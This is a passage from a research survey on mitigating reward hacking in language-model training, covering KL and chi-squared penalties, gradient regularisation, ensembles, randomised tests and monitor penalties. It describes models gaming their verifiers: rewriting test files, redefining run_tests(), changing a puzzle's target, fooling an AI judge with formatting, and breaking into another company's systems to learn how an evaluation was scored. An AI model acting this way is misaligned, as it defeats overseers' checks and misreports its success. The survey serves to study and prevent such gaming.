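*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this prediction as a baseline and studies how training departs from it. The researchers trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. The model could give only 100 answers, so they could compute the probability of every one. Most of these runs had no KL penalty. Before this training, the accepted wrong answers, or hacks, made up about 13% of the rewarded answers. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer on each problem, training cut that share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the average share was 16%, with large differences between runs. At a higher learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average.

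The difference arises because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an answer that passes on one problem becomes more likely on all of them, and an answer that fails becomes less likely. Training is therefore most likely to strengthen a hack that works on many tasks, such as editing the test file, even if the model started with no special preference for it.

### How far a policy can safely move

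In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true objective. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with this model, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models.

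The true reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true reward in reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. They also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy produces $n$ outputs and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. There the curve was $d\,(a - bd)$, which peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at its starting level by $d = a/b$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the first formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

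Gao and colleagues turned the KL penalty off for most of these experiments. When they varied it, the penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would have, but it didn't raise the true reward at any given distance from the starting policy. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits the damage from a bad proxy but doesn't steer the policy towards real improvements.

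Distance from the trusted policy is also an inconsistent measure of how strongly a policy has been optimized for the proxy. Picking the best of 60,000 samples moves the policy only about 10 nats, while reinforcement learning used far more KL to get comparable results. A limit that is safe for one training method may therefore be a poor one for another.

The right limit also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model training as choosing the best of many random outputs using $M$ noisy comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. They prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

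$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}.$$

A budget much below $\log M$ uses less than the data could support, and one much above it risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 nats to the useful budget, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 would raise the gain by about 11%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true rewards, their law explained 97–99% of the variation.

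### Errors that outgrow the penalty

The penalty $\beta\log(1/\varepsilon)$ grows slowly as hacks become rarer. The penalty for a one-in-a-billion hack is 1.5 times that for a one-in-a-million hack. This matters more for a reward model, whose scores may have no upper limit, than for a test suite with a maximum reward of 1. If rarer errors also get higher scores, their reward can grow faster than their penalty.

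*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this happens when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. For example, suppose the reference policy produces an output with a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. The penalty for always producing such outputs is $3\beta\log t$, while the gain in reward is at least about $t$. With $\beta = 1$ and $t = 1{,}000$, the penalty is about 21 and the gain is about 1,000.

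The policy can do even better by hacking rarely. Suppose it produces outputs with rewards above $t$ with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. These outputs raise the average reward by about 10 or more. The table gives the KL divergence for this heavy-tailed case and for a light-tailed one, in which the reference probability of a reward above $t$ is $e^{-t}$.

| Reward threshold $t$ | Share of outputs above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
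|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the reward gain stays the same. In the last row, the policy differs from the reference on about one output in 100,000. If the extra reward on those outputs is all error, the policy is no more useful than the reference. Replacing the 10 with a larger number can make the average reward arbitrarily high while the KL penalty stays close to zero. The sum $Z(x)$ in the exact solution is infinite here, so the objective has no best policy at any $\beta$.

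Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit.

They then used two open reward models to score outputs from an ordinary chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. They also searched for strings that one of the reward models would score unusually high. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from the reference but raise its average reward by only about 0.02. So the heavy-tailed failure probably didn't threaten these reward models, although a stronger search could still find worse strings.

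This doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues observed a fall in true reward, since light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause one. Kwa and colleagues think the errors aren't independent in practice, because whatever earns an undeserved high score may also make an output worse. A designer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but this causes problems when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

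### Charging for the situations a policy reaches

*Correlated Proxies* changes both the penalty formula and the behaviour it applies to. It considers a proxy reasonable if it tracks the true objective under ordinary behaviour. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps counting for less. A proxy is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ when states and actions are drawn from $\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for this proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

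One of its examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true objective is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal driving. But a policy optimised for speed makes the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under normal driving is no evidence that higher speed still means shorter commutes when the on-ramps are blocked.

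The paper proves a lower bound on the true improvement. With $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ for the policy's improvements over the reference, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy,

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})}\right),$$

where the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1$ over the states and actions that $\pi$ visits. The bound requires that $\pi$ never does anything that has zero probability under the reference. Take $r = 0.8$ and a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 2, the true reward must rise by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference.

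Maximising the right-hand side amounts to maximising the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A weaker correlation calls for a heavier charge.

This penalty grows much faster than the KL penalty as a hack becomes rarer under the reference policy. Suppose a policy otherwise follows the reference but raises the probability of a hack from $\varepsilon$ to a much larger $q$. Then $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about $q/\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the penalty per unit of hack probability is about $\lambda/\sqrt\varepsilon$. For a one-in-a-million hack that is $1{,}000\lambda$, compared with $13.8\beta$ under KL. For a one-in-a-billion hack it is about $31{,}600\lambda$, compared with $20.7\beta$. The penalty also rules out the heavy-tailed example above, because the penalty per unit probability of a reward above $t$ is $\lambda t^{1.5}$, which grows faster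 than the reward. If the proxy reward has finite variance under the reference policy, it cannot rise by more than $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

The second change is to compare the states that the policies reach as well as the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy rewards low spending on insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference each time, which looks like a small change in actions, and still drive the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for agents that take many steps.

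*Correlated Proxies* reports the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher rewards are better, and the traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
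| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the reference. In the glucose simulation, nearly all of the benefit came from comparing states. Switching from KL to chi-squared added little there, but mattered more in the tomato-watering task. For a language model trained on human preferences, the score rose from 16.37 to 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and to 16.81 with the KL penalty. The 0.13 difference between the penalties is smaller than the variation between the KL runs, so it is weak evidence for changing the standard method.

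Choosing the best strength for each method required the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. The theory's own recommendation for $\lambda$ depends on $r$, which is usually unknown too. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, try to reduce this dependence on one particular proxy. They imagine an adversary that picks the worst reward function for the policy out of all those with correlation $r$ to the proxy, and they train the policy to do as well as possible against that choice. The adversary's best choice has a formula, which turns the problem into maximising

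$$r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}) - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}.$$

This is again a lower bound on the true improvement. The subtraction inside the square root removes the penalty for the part of the policy's movement that the proxy accounts for. With $r = 0.8$, a proxy improvement of 1 and $\chi^2 = 1$, the new bound guarantees an improvement of 0.8, while the earlier one guarantees 0.5. At $\chi^2 = 2$, the two bounds are almost equal.

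In experiments on the same environments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case rewards than the earlier method's policies and, in the language task, than a policy trained on an ensemble of reward models. This is less surprising because they trained for the worst case. Their policies' true rewards were competitive with the earlier method's. They chose $r$ by worst-case performance, so they didn't need the true reward to tune it.

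They also found a practical weakness in the earlier method. Nobody can compute $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ directly in a large environment, so both methods estimate it with a second network that learns to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. A steep penalty on rare behaviour helps only if this estimate is good. The earlier method trained the network too little, and its policies still visited situations that the reference never reached. Training the network more thoroughly reduced those visits considerably.

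### Avoiding steep peaks in the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the comparison with a reference policy. They argue that a hack often sits on a sharp peak of the proxy, where a small change to the output would lose most of the reward. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar outputs, such a peak is probably an error. They therefore penalise the steepness of the objective,

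$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J_{\text{proxy}}(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters and $\nabla_\phi J_{\text{proxy}}$ is the gradient, which measures how quickly the average reward changes as the parameters change. To estimate the effect of the penalty, they nudge the parameters along the gradient and measure how the gradient itself changes. This makes each policy update slower, from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment, but generating the model's answers took 7.4 seconds anyway.

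The table gives win rates against reference answers for instruction following, and test accuracy for school mathematics.

| Task and model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, rule-based checker, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, rule-based checker, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
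| Mathematics, AI judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, AI judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last row shows the clearest case of hacking. The judge was a small language model that could see the correct answer, yet the unpenalised model's accuracy fell almost to zero. In the runs with the smaller model, the policy fooled the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags. The gradient grew as the hacking began, which fits the idea of a sharp peak.

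Another result from Ackermann and colleagues is hard to explain with the penalty formula alone. They kept the KL penalty but regularly replaced the reference policy with the current one. In theory, $k$ full rounds of this have the same optimum as a single round at $\beta/k$, so two rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the odds of the one-in-a-million hack from 0.02 to 485. In practice, the resets raised a summarisation model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no weaker fixed penalty did as well. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to long training within each round, which moved the policy into flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate. The final policy can therefore depend on how it was trained as well as on the objective's optimum.

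A gradient penalty doesn't protect against a hack that works reliably. Rewriting the test file may be such a hack, since the tests then pass however the model words the rest of its answer. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a flat but incorrect peak, although they saw no such case. Their theory also assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that neither assumption has to hold for a model working against a verifier.

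### The charge on honest improvement

A KL penalty is the same, $\beta\log(1/\varepsilon)$, for a correct solution with reference probability $\varepsilon$ as for an equally rare hack. At $\beta = 0.1$, a correct repair that the reference policy finds once in a million attempts makes up 2% of the best policy's outputs, just as the hack did. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 makes the repair much more common, along with any equally rare hack that earns as much reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no penalty of this kind can separate hacks from correct answers by itself.

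The chi-squared penalty penalises legitimate behaviour that is rare under the reference policy even more steeply. In the pandemic simulation, training on the true reward improved on the reference policy by 9.6 points, while the best policy trained with any penalty gained only 2.0. In the glucose simulation, training with the chi-squared penalty achieved about 86% of the possible gain. The results probably differ because good pandemic policies are much further from the reference policy, though *Correlated Proxies* doesn't test this directly.

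A KL penalty can noticeably reduce accuracy even with a good checker. In the mathematics experiments with a rule-based checker, it lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% but made little difference to the larger model's.

Accepting the tax doesn't guarantee protection either, because a hack that is easy to reach from ordinary behaviour has a high $\varepsilon$ and therefore incurs only a small penalty. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy a verifier and also to fool a second model that was learning to recognise human work. They found the KL penalty generally less effective than this second model at keeping outputs diverse and similar in structure to human ones.

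Developers disagree about whether to keep the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues note that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams left it out when training on tasks with rule-based rewards, so that their models could move further from the starting point. The Kimi team kept it to make training more stable.

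## Ensembles, hidden tests and randomised metrics

A penalty for leaving the reference policy does not correct the proxy's errors. A designer can also make those errors harder to exploit by requiring an output to satisfy several measures at once, or by preventing the policy from learning exactly how outputs will be scored.

### Charging for disagreement

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained to do the same job. If they make different mistakes, an output that fools one of them will probably not fool the others, so their scores will disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ into one reward: the mean $\bar R$, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance,

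$$\bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2.$$

The table applies these rules to four answers to the same question, with three reward models and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6.0 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Hack that fools model A | 12 | 4 | 5 | 7.0 | 4 | 0.7 |
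| Hack that fools all three | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9.0 | 8 | 8.7 |
| Better but unfamiliar answer | 4 | 8 | 9 | 7.0 | 4 | 4.7 |

The hack that fools only model A has a higher mean score than the ordinary good answer. Taking the minimum score reverses that order, and so does the variance penalty, which subtracts 6.3 points from the hack and 0.3 from the ordinary answer. Neither rule helps against the hack that fools all three models. Both also rank the better but unfamiliar answer below the ordinary one, because model A scores it too low. Penalising disagreement, like a KL penalty, discourages unfamiliar good work as well as hacks.

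These rules make sense only if the models' scores are comparable. A reward model trained on pairs of answers learns how much better one answer is than another, so adding a constant to all its scores for a question doesn't change its predictions. Different models can therefore have different constants, and taking the minimum might just select the model with the lowest one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by training each model to make its two scores for a pair add up to roughly zero.

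Coste and colleagues used the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large reward model stands in for the true objective. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. When the proxy picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The true reward never started to fall under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did under the plain mean when the labels were noisy.

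In reinforcement learning, using the minimum or the variance penalty reduced the fall, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$). With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent the fall, which noticeably lowered performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch, differing only in their random seeds, and built five reward models from each. On a summarisation task, they used the reward models to pick the best of several summaries and compared it with the starting policy's output. Summaries picked by an ensemble of reward models built from different language models won 90% of these comparisons, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built from a single language model and 85.3% for a single reward model.

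But the policies still found hacks that worked on every member of the ensemble. The share of answers in list format rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length, but when policies were trained for factual accuracy, their summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensemble members usually disagree about borderline cases but can all be wrong in the same way about outputs far from their training data, and optimisation pushes the policy towards such outputs.

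Enlarging the ensemble doesn't solve this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models' errors average out to zero, training on a larger and larger ensemble approaches the policy that the true reward would produce. If the models share a bias, training approaches the policy that suits the biased average. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much each extra judge adds. If $J$ judges make errors of the same typical size, with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

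$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In their tests, four real judges were worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even a thousand judges would be worth only 1.8.

The judges' scores can't reveal a shared error either. If every judge gives an answer 8, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and every judge overrated it by 3. The only way to tell is to check the answer by other means.

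Afrin and Shihab also compared rules for combining five judges' scores to pick the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The mean of all five scores picked better answers than the average single judge did. Two more conservative rules, taking the minimum score and penalising disagreement, did not do detectably better than the mean. The comparison had little statistical power, because the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, but it gives conservative rules less support than Coste and colleagues' results do.

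Ensembles remain the main way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). Checks of different types may share fewer errors than several models of the same type. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier work that supplemented a rule-based verifier with either a preference model or a language model that checked whether the answer met the request's intent. The extra model uses memory and computation during training.

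### Tests that defeat memorised answers

A set of software tests has the same weakness as a single reward model if the policy can learn what the tests contain. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns that a verifier that runs only visible tests can reward code that doesn't do what the task requires, and proposes probing verifiers for such faults before training starts. Another remedy is to test the code on inputs the model could not have predicted. A program that correctly handles only half of all possible inputs passes ten randomly drawn tests about once in a thousand attempts.

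In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The ordinary verifier checks only that the rule labels every listed train correctly, so a model can pass by writing that train 0 is eastbound and train 1 is westbound. Helff and colleagues therefore checked each answer a second time after renaming all the trains and cars but leaving their colours and other properties unchanged. The renaming invalidates a list of names without affecting the rule about red cars.

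Some models made the list look like a rule, writing in effect that a train is eastbound if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on. A filter for bare lists would miss this, but renaming catches it.

OpenAI's GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 368 of 1,000 puzzles, and the larger GPT-5 took it on 4. GPT-5 mini took it on 83 at its highest reasoning setting and on none at its lowest. Over 90% of all shortcuts were on the harder half of the puzzles. This fits the arithmetic of GRPO, which reinforces a hack most on tasks the model can't solve without hacking.

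Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to training with verifiers, because they found none in models trained without them. This comparison is weak evidence, since they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models trained with verifiers also took no shortcuts. Their controlled experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the renaming verifier. In the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, scores on the ordinary and renamed checks separated at around step 250. By the end, it scored about 3.5 points higher on the ordinary check, on a reward scale that went up to 10. The gap stayed close to zero in the copy trained with the renaming verifier.

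The renaming doesn't have to be secret. Even a model that can predict it can't gain reward by listing names, because it has no access to the new names when it writes its answer. A fixed set of hidden tests gives weaker protection, since a hack that happens to pass them still gets full reward. But renaming works only because it leaves the right answer unchanged. Testing a function on fresh inputs does too, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for judging whether an essay is insightful.

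### Which errors training exploits

Researchers disagree about how much a verifier's errors matter. *Wrong the Same Way* describes two views. In the first, training works despite the errors, and any hacking comes from the starting model. In the second, training amplifies the hacking. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found that some types of error did no harm and others did a lot.

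In their experiment, a model explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, and the researchers can compute exactly which ones decided the outcome. The true reward is high if the explanation cites the deciding features (recall) and few others (precision). They trained separate copies of one 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, each using either the exact verifier or one of seven degraded types. The true reward started at 0.73. Where a table row gives two figures, they come from two separate runs.

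| Verifier | Flaw | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Recall only | Ignores precision | 0.69 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 0.71 |
| Noisy, 5% | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.82 |
| Noisy, 15% | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 |
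| Noisy, 30% | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.64 |
| Out of date | Lacks one of the program's rules | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Coarse | Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.84, 0.81 |
| AI judge | Relies on a language model to read the explanation | 0.87 |

The sufficiency and recall-only verifiers trained the model to pad its explanations. In one sufficiency run, the verifier's score on new cases reached 0.94 while the true reward fell to 0.67. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three decided the outcome. If those eight include all three, recall is 1 but precision is only 0.375, and their harmonic mean, which the true reward uses, is 0.55. Adding a measure of precision therefore removes most of the gain from padding. A second recall-only verifier would have added nothing, because citing irrelevant features lowers precision but not recall.

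The outcome-only verifier failed in a different way: it gave nearly every attempt full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The out-of-date verifier often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly, and it did no measurable harm.

Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these results without training a model. They measured how often a verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher, and whether it overrated explanations on average. At the same rate of ranking errors, verifiers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. When they repeated the sufficiency test ten times with other models and software, the true reward always ended lower than with the exact verifier, but the gap was 0.02 to 0.10 instead of the original 0.22. Each run used a single verifier throughout, so the experiment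 doesn't show whether a changing mixture would be harder to game.

It does show that randomness in a score can do harm. With 15% noise, the verifier misread at least one feature in about 80% of explanations, and the model ended up worse than it started. This noise was unrelated to gaming, so it made good and bad explanations harder to tell apart without reducing the incentive to pad.

### Randomised and undisclosed criteria

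The case for unpredictable criteria is much older than machine learning. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which parts the examiners would test. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) worked out when this reasoning holds.

In their model, an employer wants balanced effort on two tasks. One task is $\lambda$ times as hard for the worker as the other, and only the worker knows which. For a worker who finds the first task easier, efforts of $e_1$ and $e_2$ cost $\tfrac12(e_1 + \lambda e_2)^2$. If both tasks pay the same known rate, the worker does only the easier one. Paying more for the task that one worker finds harder doesn't help, because a worker who finds it easier will take the same contract and do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu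 of contracts with known, fixed rates can get both types of worker to do both tasks.

Now suppose the employer flips a coin, after the worker has finished, to decide which task to pay for, at a rate of $\beta$ per unit. A worker who dislikes risk will do some of each task as insurance. If $r$ measures the dislike of risk, the best choice satisfies

$$e_1 - e_2 = \frac{\ln \lambda}{r\beta},$$

as long as this leaves some effort for the harder task. The table uses $\lambda = 1.2$.

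| Scheme | Dislike of risk, $r$ | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks pay 5 | Any | 5.0 | 0 |
| A coin picks one task to pay 10 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| A coin picks one task to pay 10 | 0.01 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| A coin picks one task to pay 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The worker bears more risk under the coin flip and so needs higher pay to accept the job. Ederer and colleagues show that a transparent contract is better for the employer if the worker has no private information, if balanced effort isn't valuable enough, or if the worker's dislike of risk is too weak to produce effort on both tasks.

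The last condition is a problem for applying this result to training. Standard reinforcement learning roughly maximises average reward, which puts the policy in the table's last row. Hidden weights that average one half on each measure then have about the same effect as published weights of one half.

A designer can also get the balance by rewarding the lower of the two scores. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that if employers could use any pay formula, however complicated, some transparent formula would be cheaper than the coin flip. They set such formulas aside partly because workers find them hard to understand. Nobody has to explain the reward formula to a policy in training, so the argument for secrecy is weaker there, at least when the designer can measure both tasks every time. Random selection remains useful when measuring everything is impractical, for instance to choose which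 tests to run or which outputs to audit.

Randomness can also deter people who are indifferent to risk. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half of all applicants are qualified and score 2, while the rest are unqualified and score 1. Acceptance is worth 1, and manipulating a score from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If the firm accepts only people with a 2, everyone else manipulates and gets in, so half its decisions are wrong. No other fixed rule does better. If the firm instead announces that it will accept everyone with a 2 and a random half of those with a 1, manipulation raises the chance of acceptance by 0.5 at a cost of 0.5. Nobody gains from it, and 75% of decisions are correct.

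The firm keeps only the outcome of each draw secret. Randomness works here by reducing the gain from manipulation, but it also means the firm accepts half of the unqualified applicants. Braverman and Garg extend the result to many scores. They show that, under some conditions on costs, at least one of the most efficient rules raises the chance of acceptance so gradually that no manipulation is worth its cost. Efficiency here means accuracy minus what qualified people spend on manipulation. For a policy that maximises average reward, the designer can replace the draw with partial credit, since a guaranteed reward of 0.5 has the same average as a coin flip between 0 and 1.

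The firm also has to stick to its random rule. Once nobody manipulates, it could get every decision right by accepting only people with a 2, and applicants who expect that will start manipulating again. Braverman and Garg prove that any random rule more accurate than the best fixed rule gives the firm this incentive to abandon it. A developer that writes its own training code can commit more easily than a university competing with others for students.

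### What secrecy costs

Hiding how a metric works can weaken the guidance it gives honest people. A loan applicant who doesn't know what the lender measures can't tell which improvements will count. Ederer and colleagues cite work by Philippe Jehiel in which hiding information can help an employer overall, even though workers adapt less well to what the job needs. One compromise, used in examinations, is to publish the syllabus and hide only the questions. This preserves most of the guidance if the questions represent the syllabus fairly. It doesn't help when the criterion itself is hidden, and Braverman and Garg note growing public concern about the transparency of such algorithms.

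A policy in training learns through the reward, and random tests make that reward noisy even if the developer discloses the objective. A good program may draw an unusually hard set of tests and score below a worse one. Running more tests per attempt reduces this noise but takes more computation.

Secrecy also makes information about the scoring valuable. In the coin-flip example with $r = 0.1$, the worker's payoff after effort costs is worth about 10. A worker who learned the result in advance could earn 50 if it favoured the easier task and about 35 if it favoured the harder one. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had broken into another company's systems, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

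Braverman and Garg doubt that an algorithm can stay secret, because some information about it will leak over time. Even without a break-in, training can leak information about hidden tests that never change, because the policy gradually adapts to them.

A designer can reduce both risks by drawing the tests only after the model submits its answer, as in Helff and colleagues' renaming. The model then has no answer key to steal in advance, and a stored answer to one draw is of little use on the next. Gaps that every draw shares still remain, which is one reason to use verifiers that change in response to the policy. The model also must not have access to the program that makes the draw, since an agent that can edit it doesn't need to predict the result.

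## Penalties for detected gaming during training

Hidden tests stop helping once the policy finds a hack that passes them. If a monitor can recognise the hack, the trainer can still take the reward away. Becker's calculation then applies, with the monitor determining the chance of detection and the trainer choosing the punishment. But the monitor's mistakes also shape what the policy learns, and the monitor usually isn't updated as the policy changes.

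### Two environments with a known loophole

To test whether a penalty works, researchers need a task where they can easily tell hacks from honest solutions. Much of the evidence comes from two coding environments designed this way.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems from LeetCode. Code earns a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. According to the prompt, a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. If the model's answer defines a function with that name, the new function replaces the real one. A hack is code that passes the model's own version but fails the real tests. Some of the model's versions checked nothing, while others expected the wrong answers its code produced. Nobody told the model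 to do this, but without a monitor every training run on the standard problems ended in hacking. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacked if hacks outnumber correct answers or if the model's success rate collapses.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it returns edited versions of both, so it can rewrite the test or change the puzzle. One model had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. After several failed attempts, it changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. The true objective is easy to measure because a program can check the answer against the original puzzle.

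Only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues tested learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then had models imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which roughly 1.2% were hacks. After that, reinforcement learning brought one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to a hacking rate of over 96%. The researchers tested penalties on this model.

### How large the penalty has to be

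Khalifa and colleagues used a flat penalty, which takes the same amount $p$ from every detected hack:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the solution is correct and passes the test,} \\ 1-p & \text{if it passes the test by hacking,} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails the test.} \end{cases}$$

In this environment, comparing the returned files with the originals always reveals tampering. Khalifa and colleagues tried penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. All three brought the hacking rate below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the model kept improving at solving the puzzles.

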